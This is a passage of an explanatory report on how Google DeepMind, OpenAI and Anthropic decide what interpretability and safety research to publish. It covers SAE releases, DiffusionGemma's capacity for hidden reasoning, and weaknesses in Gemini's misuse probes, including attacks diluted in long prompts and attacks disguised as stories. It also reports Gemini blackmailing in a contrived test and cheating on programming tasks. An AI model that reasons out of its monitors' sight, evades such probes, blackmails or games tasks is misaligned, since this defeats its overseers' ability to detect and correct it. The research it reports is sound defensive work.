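On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the essay, the Google DeepMind team released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and related tools covering every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it, around five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

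According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, ten models in total. Each layer has SAEs at three points, plus transcoders, with either about 16,000 or 262,000 features. At four depths in each model, the team added a wider range of settings, including SAEs with up to a million features. For the two smallest sizes, it also trained cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used for circuit tracing nine months earlier.

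The new SAEs also use an idea from the March 2025 update. The usual sparsity penalty depends only on how many features are active on average, so two features that are each active on 10% of tokens get the same penalty as one that is active on 20% and another that never is. Features that are active very often tend to be hard to interpret, so the team added a term based on the square of each feature's frequency. The squares sum to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for the first pair and 0.2² = 0.04 for the second, so the first pair gets a smaller penalty.

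Google DeepMind said that, to its knowledge, Gemma Scope 2 was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. This is plausible, because OpenAI's public SAEs are for GPT-2 small, and Anthropic's four open NLAs total only about 230 billion parameters, even counting two full copies of the model in each.

In the announcement, Google DeepMind repeated that it had given basic SAE research lower priority, and said it hoped the tools would still be useful to others. The size of the release therefore doesn't show that the team thought SAEs were the best tool available. The company spent heavily on tools for outsiders after its own researchers had largely moved on to other work. This is good evidence that the team is willing to share, though tools are easier to give away when they are no longer central to the team's own plans.

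### DiffusionGemma

In June 2026 the team was just as open about DiffusionGemma, a newer kind of Gemma model. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, whereas ordinary language models write one token at a time. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that people can't read directly. These numbers could let the model do a lot of hidden reasoning.

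In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured the risk by "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of calculations a model can do without passing through something people can read. Their upper bound was 21,235 steps for the ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same base architecture and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, or 28.6 times as many. If people can read what passes between revisions, the upper bound for DiffusionGemma falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

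To test whether people can read the lists of numbers, the researchers restricted them to information about a few likely tokens. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% did not reduce the model's scores on maths, science and coding tests. Most of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near that position. The researchers found that DiffusionGemma's written reasoning was about as useful for monitoring as Gemma 4's. They warned that future models with a different design or more reinforcement learning could be much harder to read.

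The paper describes DiffusionGemma's architecture and sampling procedure in detail, and the software for calculating serial depth is public. Engels and colleagues gave serial depths for four ordinary Gemma 4 models but none for Gemini. Serial depth depends partly on how many layers a model has and on its residual width, so publishing it for Gemini would give outsiders a clue about its architecture.

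### Misuse probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the team's work on Gemini's internals in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds very little computation, because Gemini already computes the activations to answer the user.

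Simple probes failed badly when the attack was a small part of a long prompt. The simplest one gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 describe an attack and score 4, and the rest are harmless code that scores -1. The average is -0.75, so the probe treats the prompt as safe. The researchers' "MultiMax" design uses the highest score instead of the average:

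$$f = \sum_{h}\max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation on token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and each $v_h$ is a pattern the probe has learned to detect. With one pattern and the same scores as before, the result is 4, and the probe catches the attack. But a single odd token can set off a false alarm, and some versions flagged a large share of harmless long prompts. For further tests, the team chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

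| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Selected probe | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

The disguised attacks in the last column are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. No detector did well on them. Overall, the selected probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

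Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper therefore gives attackers some idea of how this kind of defence works and where it is weak. It also includes the probes' learning rate, the size of their internal network, the number of examples in each dataset and the weight the team gave to each kind of error, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

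The omissions mostly concern Gemini and the data. The researchers call the length of an activation $d$ without giving its value, and describe the layer only as "halfway through the model". They explain how colleagues and cybersecurity experts made the datasets but don't release the cyberattack data. They also withhold the prompts that generated the disguised attacks, and the version of Gemini without safety training that they used to judge whether those attacks had worked.

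An appendix repeats some of the work using Gemma 2 9B and 12 public datasets. Outsiders can reproduce this part, but it doesn't test the paper's main finding. An attention probe, an existing design that weights some tokens more than others, was among the best on the public datasets, but on Gemini it missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. The public datasets lack the sudden change from short training examples to very long prompts that caused these misses.

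### The origins of Gemini's behaviour

Two of the interpretability team's June 2026 updates study how training affects Gemini's behaviour and don't examine its internal computations. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them only SFT, and compared them with the models on sale. They tested how often the models behaved badly in moral dilemmas, refused harmless requests, cheated on programming tasks and recognised that they were in a test. The results were very similar, so the later stages of Gemini's training seem to have little effect on these properties.

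Nobody outside Google can repeat this, because it requires access to the pretrained models. The post also doesn't describe the SFT data, which is the supposed cause. Commenters asked which kinds of training counted as SFT and whether the data and settings were exactly those of the production models. One suggested that Google might simply be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety.

The next post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, looked at three faults that Gemini picks up during SFT. It expresses negative emotion when a user keeps saying it is wrong, it sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and it blackmails people in one highly contrived test. Google DeepMind's researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the public training data of Olmo, an open model, and varied which model had written the replies. Replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro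 passed on the blackmail and the confusion about dates, while the replies in Olmo's own data mostly did not.

Removing suspicious examples was surprisingly ineffective. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two models' replies mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think similar behaviour in the remaining replies may still cause the confusion.

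Google DeepMind was frank about Gemini's faults in this post, and the finding could help any company that trains models on another model's replies. The post gives the source of the Olmo prompts and the number of examples in each group, but no comparable description of the data Google used to train Gemini. Readers can therefore learn how a fault spreads, but they cannot look for its source in Gemini's training data.

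### The July 2026 summary

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe two years of research by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which includes the interpretability researchers. They write that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. The interpretability researchers helped build Gemini's misuse defences and "published some of our learnings" in the paper on probes. The interpretability researchers also built AI agents that quickly find behavioural differences between models, and the company has already used these agents in several alignment projects.

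The summary is unusual because it also mentions unpublished work. Shah and Farquhar write of the team's contribution to safeguards against severe risks that "most of this work is not published." They don't give a reason or say how much of the work involves interpretability. They say that recent research on using debates between AI systems to supervise them is not published "yet". Some of it may be unfinished, or waiting for approval at the company, which reportedly delays certain papers by six months. Shah and Farquhar also don't say how many probes Gemini uses, what else the probes look for or how well they work on real traffic.

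### Gemma and Gemini compared

| Item | Gemma | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Public | Private |
| Trained tools | SAEs and transcoders for every Gemma 3 model | None with the published work |
| Layer studied | Exact, such as layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B | "Halfway through the model" |
| Residual width | Public, through the weights | Written as $d$ |
| Probe design and settings | Published | Published |
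| Test results | Published | Published, including unflattering ones |
| Test data | Mostly public datasets | Mostly internal datasets, described but not released |

Six of the seven people who wrote the Gemini probe paper also worked on the DiffusionGemma paper five months later, so a difference in the researchers' habits is unlikely to explain the contrast.

Google DeepMind's record is better evidence than OpenAI's 2024 SAE release that disclosure depends on whether the weights are public, because the Gemma models are recent and much larger than GPT-2 small. The comparison between Gemma and Gemini is still imperfect, since much of the Gemini work aims to stop attackers, who might benefit from a copy of the probe or its test data.

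Expense may also explain some of the gap. Google DeepMind found internal methods expensive to use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may never have trained a full set of SAEs for Gemini that it could release. But expense does not explain why the probe paper omits the layer number and the value of $d$.

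## The reasons the companies give in writing

Google DeepMind gave no reason for leaving Gemini's residual width and exact layer out of its paper on misuse probes. All three companies have explained some publishing decisions elsewhere, but usually decisions to withhold something other than interpretability research, such as a model's size or the reasoning it writes out before answering. Those explanations are still relevant because an SAE for a closed model would reveal some of the same information.

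### Stated reasons as evidence

A company that withholds something for commercial reasons may cite safety, because protecting the public sounds better than protecting profits. Suppose that companies with a safety motive cite safety 95% of the time and commercial reasons 5% of the time, while companies with a commercial motive cite safety 60% of the time and commercial reasons 40%. These numbers are made up, but companies probably do hide commercial motives more often than safety ones. A reader who starts out thinking the two motives equally likely would be only 61% confident that the motive is safety if the company cites safety (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60)), but 89% confident that it is commercial if the company cites commercial reasons (0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05)).

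An admission against interest, a statement that harms the speaker's own interests, is much better evidence than a flattering statement, but only if the harm is real. A chief executive who talks about commercial advantage may be trying to impress investors, in which case the remark isn't much of an admission. A company can also back up a stated reason by giving up money to act on it.

### Anthropic's three categories of research

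In its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic sorted its research into three areas. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, and includes making language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests whether models really are aligned and how well those training methods work. Anthropic put mechanistic interpretability under alignment science.

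Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This concern about the danger of publishing applies only to capabilities research. Anthropic gave no publishing rule for the other two areas, though it said it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research. Its plans for alignment science depend on other people seeing the results, because if safe AI turned out to be almost impossible to build, Anthropic wanted strong enough evidence to persuade the world's institutions to stop.

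Anthropic didn't mention competition as a reason for withholding capabilities research, although keeping efficient training methods from rivals helps a company that sells models. Its behaviour at the time gives the hazard reason some support. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic probably lost some early customers by waiting. This is weaker evidence about the company's motives today, when it is heading for a stock-market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

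The three categories don't settle whether Anthropic should publish an interpretability result that also improves capabilities. Suppose researchers studying how Claude stores facts happen to find a way to train models with half the computing power. The work would be alignment science if classified by its aim, but capabilities research if classified by its effect. Anthropic could withhold the result under its stated rule, and its competitors would lose the most. The essay gives a reason not to publish only for capabilities research, so Templeton and colleagues presumably had cases like this in mind when they referred readers of their SAE paper to it for safety considerations in publishing.

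Anthropic argued in a footnote that researchers can't do interpretability on large models with only an ordinary customer's access, and that it therefore had to develop such models itself. Outsiders who study Claude face the same obstacle.

### Amodei on commercial use

Two years later, in his April 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek "a unique advantage" from it. He had just urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and he told competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain this advantage, "you too should invest more in interpretability".

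Earlier in the essay, he gave the example of mortgage lenders, who are legally required to be able to explain their decisions and so can't use models that nobody can explain. A company that could reliably explain its model's decisions might be able to sell to lenders when its rivals could not.

The statement shows that Anthropic saw commercial value in interpretability, but it is poor evidence that the company withholds this research for commercial reasons. Amodei wanted to provoke his rivals, so he had a reason to exaggerate the threat. He proposed that they respond by investing more, which suggests that he expected the advantage to come from investment rather than secrecy. Anthropic could also publish its methods and still be the only company able to explain Claude's decisions to customers, because no other company has Claude's weights.

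In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought this would let companies learn from each other. Companies would have to describe their tests but could still keep their trained tools and model details secret.

### OpenAI from its Charter to GPT-4

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it then published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety research to become more important, and promised to promote the wide adoption of research that makes advanced AI safe. If interpretability counts as safety research, the Charter gives OpenAI a reason to publish more of it.

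OpenAI did go on to publish less, and it gave reasons beyond those in the Charter. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" for omitting further details of GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness.

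The GPT-4 report withheld details of the model's architecture, citing competition and safety. Those details include the residual width, which an SAE for GPT-4 would disclose. OpenAI did not explain why it withheld its GPT-4 SAEs in 2024, but the decision is what one would expect if it was still following the report's policy. In that case, both reasons applied to the SAEs, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

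The day after GPT-4 launched, The Verge's James Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, on why the company had withheld details about the model. Sutskever said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become a stronger reason as models became capable of more harm.

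This is the clearest admission against interest in these statements. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and under its Charter its primary duty is to humanity, so its chief scientist would have looked better if he had given safety as the main reason. He was also senior enough to know why the company had left the details out. But he was talking about the design of one model, more than three and a half years ago, and he didn't mention interpretability.

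Some people suggested to Vincent that OpenAI also had an unstated reason, which was worry about legal liability, since language models learn from text that probably includes copyrighted work. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

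In January 2016, when OpenAI was publicly promising to collaborate freely with others, Sutskever told Elon Musk in a private email that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as the company got closer to building AI. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in March 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, but ended the quotation there. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* gives the rest of the sentence, in which Sutskever calls sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

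The email shows that a company can have commercial reasons to publish research as well as to withhold it. Researchers, presumably including those in interpretability, often want to work where they can publish. But one email isn't enough to prove TheWrap's conclusion that OpenAI's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic.

### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained in writing why they hide their models' raw reasoning. Reading this reasoning counts as interpretability only under OpenAI's broader definition, but these explanations are the closest the companies have come to saying in detail why outsiders are not allowed to see how a commercial model reached its answer.

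OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it published several full examples of o1's reasoning but said that users would see only a summary written by the model. It named three factors: user experience, competitive advantage and keeping open the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

OpenAI's argument about monitoring is that reasoning is only useful to a monitor if the model writes what it would have written anyway, so OpenAI can't train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users. Untrained reasoning may contain things that a company wouldn't want its product to say, and OpenAI didn't want users to see them. Monitoring is a reason to leave the reasoning untrained, but it doesn't require hiding it, because a company can monitor text that its customers also see. Showing the text might create pressure to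 clean it up, which would ruin it for monitoring, but OpenAI didn't make that argument in the post.

The competitive reason concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. A worked solution teaches a model much more than a bare answer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on o1's reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision to hide it. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, confirmed this reading in an online question session in early 2025, when he said that showing all of the reasoning would lead to distillation by competitors, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025). In June 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 model still usually saw only a summary, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025).

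At first, Anthropic showed users its model's largely untrained reasoning, which OpenAI had been unwilling to do. In *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025), it announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show its raw reasoning, and said it hadn't given that reasoning its usual character training. Anthropic expected users to trust Claude more if they could follow its thinking, and said its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception.

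Anthropic also listed some drawbacks of showing the model's reasoning, though it didn't mention competition. The reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its answer. Attackers could study it to find better jailbreaks, and models that learned their thoughts were visible might start to hide them. Anthropic expected the safety concerns to grow with more capable models and said it would reconsider showing the reasoning in future releases.

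Anthropic changed its policy with the next generation of models, Claude 4. Its documentation said that customers would receive a summary of the reasoning, and that this kept the benefits while "preventing misuse". The current documentation, *Thinking*, repeats this reason and says that no setting returns the raw text. Many newer models show the summary only if the customer asks for it, and several may refuse requests to include their reasoning in the answer.

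"Misuse" could mean jailbreaking, which would make this a hazard reason. In Anthropic's favour, it had already described that danger, and said it would get worse, when it changed the policy. But "misuse" could also mean distillation, which is a commercial threat. Anthropic treats distillation as a hazard too, arguing that Chinese developers use it to catch up with American ones. A company with this view can protect its product and act on a sincere safety concern with the same decision, so readers can't tell from its stated reason which motive came first.

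### Open weights

OpenAI's position on open weights has changed several times. In 2019, the company called itself cautious about GPT-2 and worried about the effects of releasing the weights. In 2023, Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its work so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In early 2025, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, as quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that this was not its highest priority.

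OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models that August. In *Our principles*, published the following April, Altman (2026) called the old concern about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry". This shows that a company can withhold something for a hazard reason that it later rejects, so even a sincere hazard reason may not be a good one. Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but the new principles don't mention publishing research, which the 2018 Charter did.

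In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He was concerned about powerful ones because, once others have the weights, developers can't easily add safeguards or monitor how people use the model, and they can't take it back. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

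Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". Opposing a ban that would have helped Anthropic gives him some credibility, though the crackdown on distillation he supports would help Anthropic too. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter. Axios pointed out that all three companies still depend on selling closed models, and the letter didn't oblige anyone to open theirs.

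The dangers Amodei gives as reasons for caution about releasing weights don't apply well to interpretability tools. Nobody can run Claude with only an SAE, so releasing an SAE wouldn't create a copy of Claude without safeguards. An SAE might help an attacker if the weights leaked, but Amodei's post is about people using whole models, and he didn't discuss interpretability tools in it.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for releasing tools

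Google DeepMind has mostly given reasons for publishing. When Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope in July 2024, they said they wanted to make more ambitious interpretability research possible. Most earlier SAE research had covered tiny models or a single layer of a larger one, whereas problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks arise only in larger models. They hoped outsiders would use Gemma Scope to study these problems and eventually help protect people from AI agents that deceive or manipulate.

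Google DeepMind's aim of making Gemma 2 the preferred model family for this research is partly competitive. If outside researchers choose Gemma over another company's open model, Google gets free research on its own model and potential recruits who already know its tools. The release also benefits the public, so the two motives are compatible here, and the release is weak evidence of what Google would do if openness and commercial interest conflicted.

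They do conflict for Gemini, where Google DeepMind has explained much less. For example, its safety team's July 2026 summary gives no reason for withholding details of its unpublished safeguards, not even that attackers could use those details.

### Written policies on interpretability

None of these documents is a formal publication policy for interpretability. Anthropic's essay comes closest, because in it the company names mechanistic interpretability and says what it generally doesn't publish. The other direct statement comes from Templeton and colleagues, who write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for safety and competitive reasons.

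| Statement | What the company withholds | Hazard reason | Commercial reason | Names interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Some future research | Safety and security | None | No |
| Anthropic's *Core views*, 2023 | Capabilities research | Speeding up AI progress | None | Yes, as a kind of safety research |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023 | Architecture, size, data and training details | Safety implications | Competition | No |
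| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Details of Claude 3 Sonnet | Safety, unspecified | Competition | Yes, in an interpretability paper |
| OpenAI on o1, 2024 | Raw reasoning | Keeping reasoning fit for monitoring | Competitive advantage | No |
| Anthropic's current documentation | Raw reasoning | "Preventing misuse" | None | No |

The commercial reasons all concern the details or output of a particular model. No company says in these statements that it would withhold an interpretability method or finding because a competitor could use it. The companies could apply such a rule internally without publishing it, and if they withheld a whole paper, the public would have no text in which to find the reason.

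## Staff accounts and press reports of internal publication review

Companies rarely publish the rules their researchers must follow to get a paper approved. Outsiders learn about publication review mostly from people who have been through it, often through journalists. Far more of these accounts are about Google than about OpenAI or Anthropic, and very few are about interpretability.

### Google's change of February 2023

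For years Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, ran his department much like a university and encouraged staff to publish as much as they could. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he announced a change at a quarterly meeting of Google's research division. According to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products. The Post cited two anonymous people who knew about the meeting.

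DeepMind was then a separate lab, and Google didn't merge its Brain team into it until that April. The new rule may therefore not have covered DeepMind's interpretability researchers.

Dean described a looser version of the policy on the record two years later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025, the interviewer asked him and Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, whether Google regretted giving away ideas that had helped its competitors so much. Shazeer was glad that the transformer had spread, but added that "these days we do publish a little less of what we're doing". Dean said that Google might not publish techniques it considers critical. It puts other techniques into products first and then decides whether to publish them, perhaps without every detail. He gave the example of low-light photography on Pixel phones, which Google released before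 publishing the research paper. He said Google publishes the rest openly to advance the field.

Dean's statement is good evidence that Google considers commercial value when deciding what to publish, because he was senior enough to know and had little to gain by saying so. Both men have since left the company. Dean didn't say how Google treats interpretability. Google seems to have put the product first with DeepMind's paper on misuse probes, which describes lessons from probes that Google had already built into Gemini and leaves out some of the details.

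### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead.

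*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, reports that certain papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the delayed papers as "strategically sensitive" work on generative AI. Three former scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rivals such as GPT-4. Some papers came out late and others were never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

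It isn't publicly known whether an interpretability paper would count as strategic. Language models are generative AI, so the rule could cover almost all of the team's research if DeepMind applied it broadly. If DeepMind applied it only to papers that would help a competitor build a better model, a study of Gemma's features would probably be exempt, but a paper explaining why part of Gemini's design works well might not be.

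A six-month wait is long in this field. Other researchers have reproduced Anthropic's methods within days or arrived at them independently, so a DeepMind team could easily lose credit for an idea while waiting. An embargo only delays a paper, but for the first six months nobody outside the company can tell whether DeepMind has delayed a paper or refused to publish it.

### The paper on ChatGPT

According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did badly, as well as work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, including a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT. Competition doesn't easily explain why DeepMind would hold back the ChatGPT paper. DeepMind cited responsible disclosure, the practice of giving another company time to fix a flaw before telling the public about it.

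The two sides disagree about whether DeepMind blocked the paper or was following a normal procedure. Responsible disclosure, a common practice in computer security, is a reason based on hazard, but it justifies delaying publication rather than refusing it permanently. Competition alone is a weak explanation, because a company that only wanted to beat OpenAI would have been happy to publicise a fault in ChatGPT. DeepMind may also have wanted to keep the two companies from publicly exposing each other's flaws, which would be a commercial reason other than secrecy.

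### DeepMind's reply

In Nolan's paraphrase, DeepMind told the Financial Times that it was still committed to publishing research, and that its policy changes were meant to let its teams keep contributing to the wider field. Investing.com described DeepMind as committed to advancing AI research "while balancing strategic and competitive interests". The company acknowledges that competition affects what it publishes only in the second version, and the quoted phrase may be the summariser's own. DeepMind does not deny the embargo or the extra approvals in either version.

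Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. DeepMind's interpretability team still made large releases, including Gemma Scope 2 less than nine months later, and in June 2026 it published posts about Gemini's faults. So the rules, as DeepMind applies them, don't stop every unflattering result about Gemini, though it is hard to tell from published work what a review does stop.

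### Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, announced on 5 March 2025, four weeks before the Financial Times report, that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting approval for papers had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined. He acknowledged that from the outside he might seem to have been publishing without trouble, but said he had managed it only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". Researchers who are less stubborn or less famous may give up, and outsiders would not know about their papers.

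Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He believes research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He also thinks scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the promotion of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. He wrote that the leadership did not share these beliefs. He kept the specifics of his complaints private, so readers can't tell which papers were affected or what the objections were.

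His second belief suggests that the reviewers were changing how papers were worded as well as deciding which ones came out. For interpretability, such editing could matter as much as a refusal to publish. For example, if a paper reported that a feature for deception was active in 16% of a model's conversations, a cautious reviewer could ask for "occasionally" instead, which would make the published finding much less useful.

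Before choosing Anthropic, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. He concluded that the company shared his philosophy on publishing security work. As he understood it, Anthropic doesn't regard training the best models or designing products as research, so it doesn't publish that work. He believed it does publish safety work because everyone needs to be safe, nobody yet knows how, and safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage".

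He attached several caveats to this. He had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He did not completely trust Anthropic, and planned to reconsider after a year. He also said that some security staff at Anthropic, as elsewhere, work on improving the product rather than on publishing. He wrote this before Anthropic had reviewed any of his papers, so he was relying on assurances from people who wanted to hire him.

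Carlini works on security, so his account doesn't directly show how either company treats interpretability. But Anthropic regards interpretability as safety research, and what it has released since then fits his description fairly well. The exception is the tools it has trained on Claude, which it keeps private.

### Why people leave, and who talks about it

Carlini is one of many researchers who have left DeepMind for Anthropic. In August 2026, Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where AI researchers and engineers work. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who had left in the past year went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, and the company's researchers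 think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

The publication rules are probably only a small part of the explanation. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. A former engineer said people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Stricter rules are part of that change, but staff could dislike it without ever having had a paper refused.

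People who leave and explain why in public aren't a typical sample of staff either. In a made-up example, a company has 200 researchers and its reviewers block papers by 10 of them. Five of those 10 leave and complain publicly about it, and five of the other 190 leave and complain publicly about something else. Half of the public accounts describe a blocked paper, although only one researcher in 20 had a paper blocked. Testimony like Carlini's is therefore much better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. The Financial Times reduced this bias somewhat by including current staff, but unhappy people are probably more willing to talk to a newspaper.

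### What DeepMind's safety team says

DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which includes its interpretability researchers, gives a milder account of life at the company. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, don't mention publication review, but they refer applicants to a list of common worries that the team answered in early 2025, and say the answers mostly still hold. One worry was that bureaucracy stifles all productivity. The team answered that there is some bureaucracy, including occasional attempts to block things for silly reasons. When something important is at stake, the researchers take it to more senior people. The main drawback is delay, which they find tolerable because they can work on other projects while they wait.

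That answer is about bureaucracy in general, so it may not include the approval of papers. It also comes from a recruiting advertisement, where staff are unlikely to criticise their employer. But it doesn't contradict Carlini. He and the safety team both describe obstacles that a determined researcher can overcome, though they disagree about how much effort that takes. The safety team may also have an easier time, since Carlini's papers were about breaking models and much interpretability research is about understanding them.

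The July 2026 post also encourages staff to advise outside researchers on projects that don't need a frontier lab's models or computing power. Over one year, about ten team members supervised some 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Staff may need fewer approvals to get ideas published this way, although neither post says whether Google reviews those papers too. This approach wouldn't work for research on Gemini's activations, which outsiders can't see.

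Rohin Shah, who leads the team, discussed what it publishes in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for Google. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked him about a criticism from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who suspected DeepMind of leaving inconvenient information out of its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. In particular, the team had relied on a test of hacking ability to conclude that the model was below a danger threshold, but hadn't published the scores.

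Shah answered that the test was still under construction. If the team published details and then changed the test, it would have to spend a whole section of the next report explaining why the scores weren't comparable. He said a test is good enough for the company's own decisions well before it is robust enough for a paper. Wiblin replied that to a cynic this would seem "awfully convenient". Shah thought the safety report exists mainly to record a formal decision that the model is safe, and that papers are the place for details other researchers can build on. He had asked policy experts who wanted more detail in the reports whether they had read the papers that already contained it, and they usually hadn't heard of them.

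This reason for not publishing is unrelated to danger or competition. It probably also applies to interpretability, because a probe can be useful inside a company long before anyone has tested it thoroughly enough for a paper. However, it only explains a delay, and a company could use it indefinitely by always having a newer version of the test in development.

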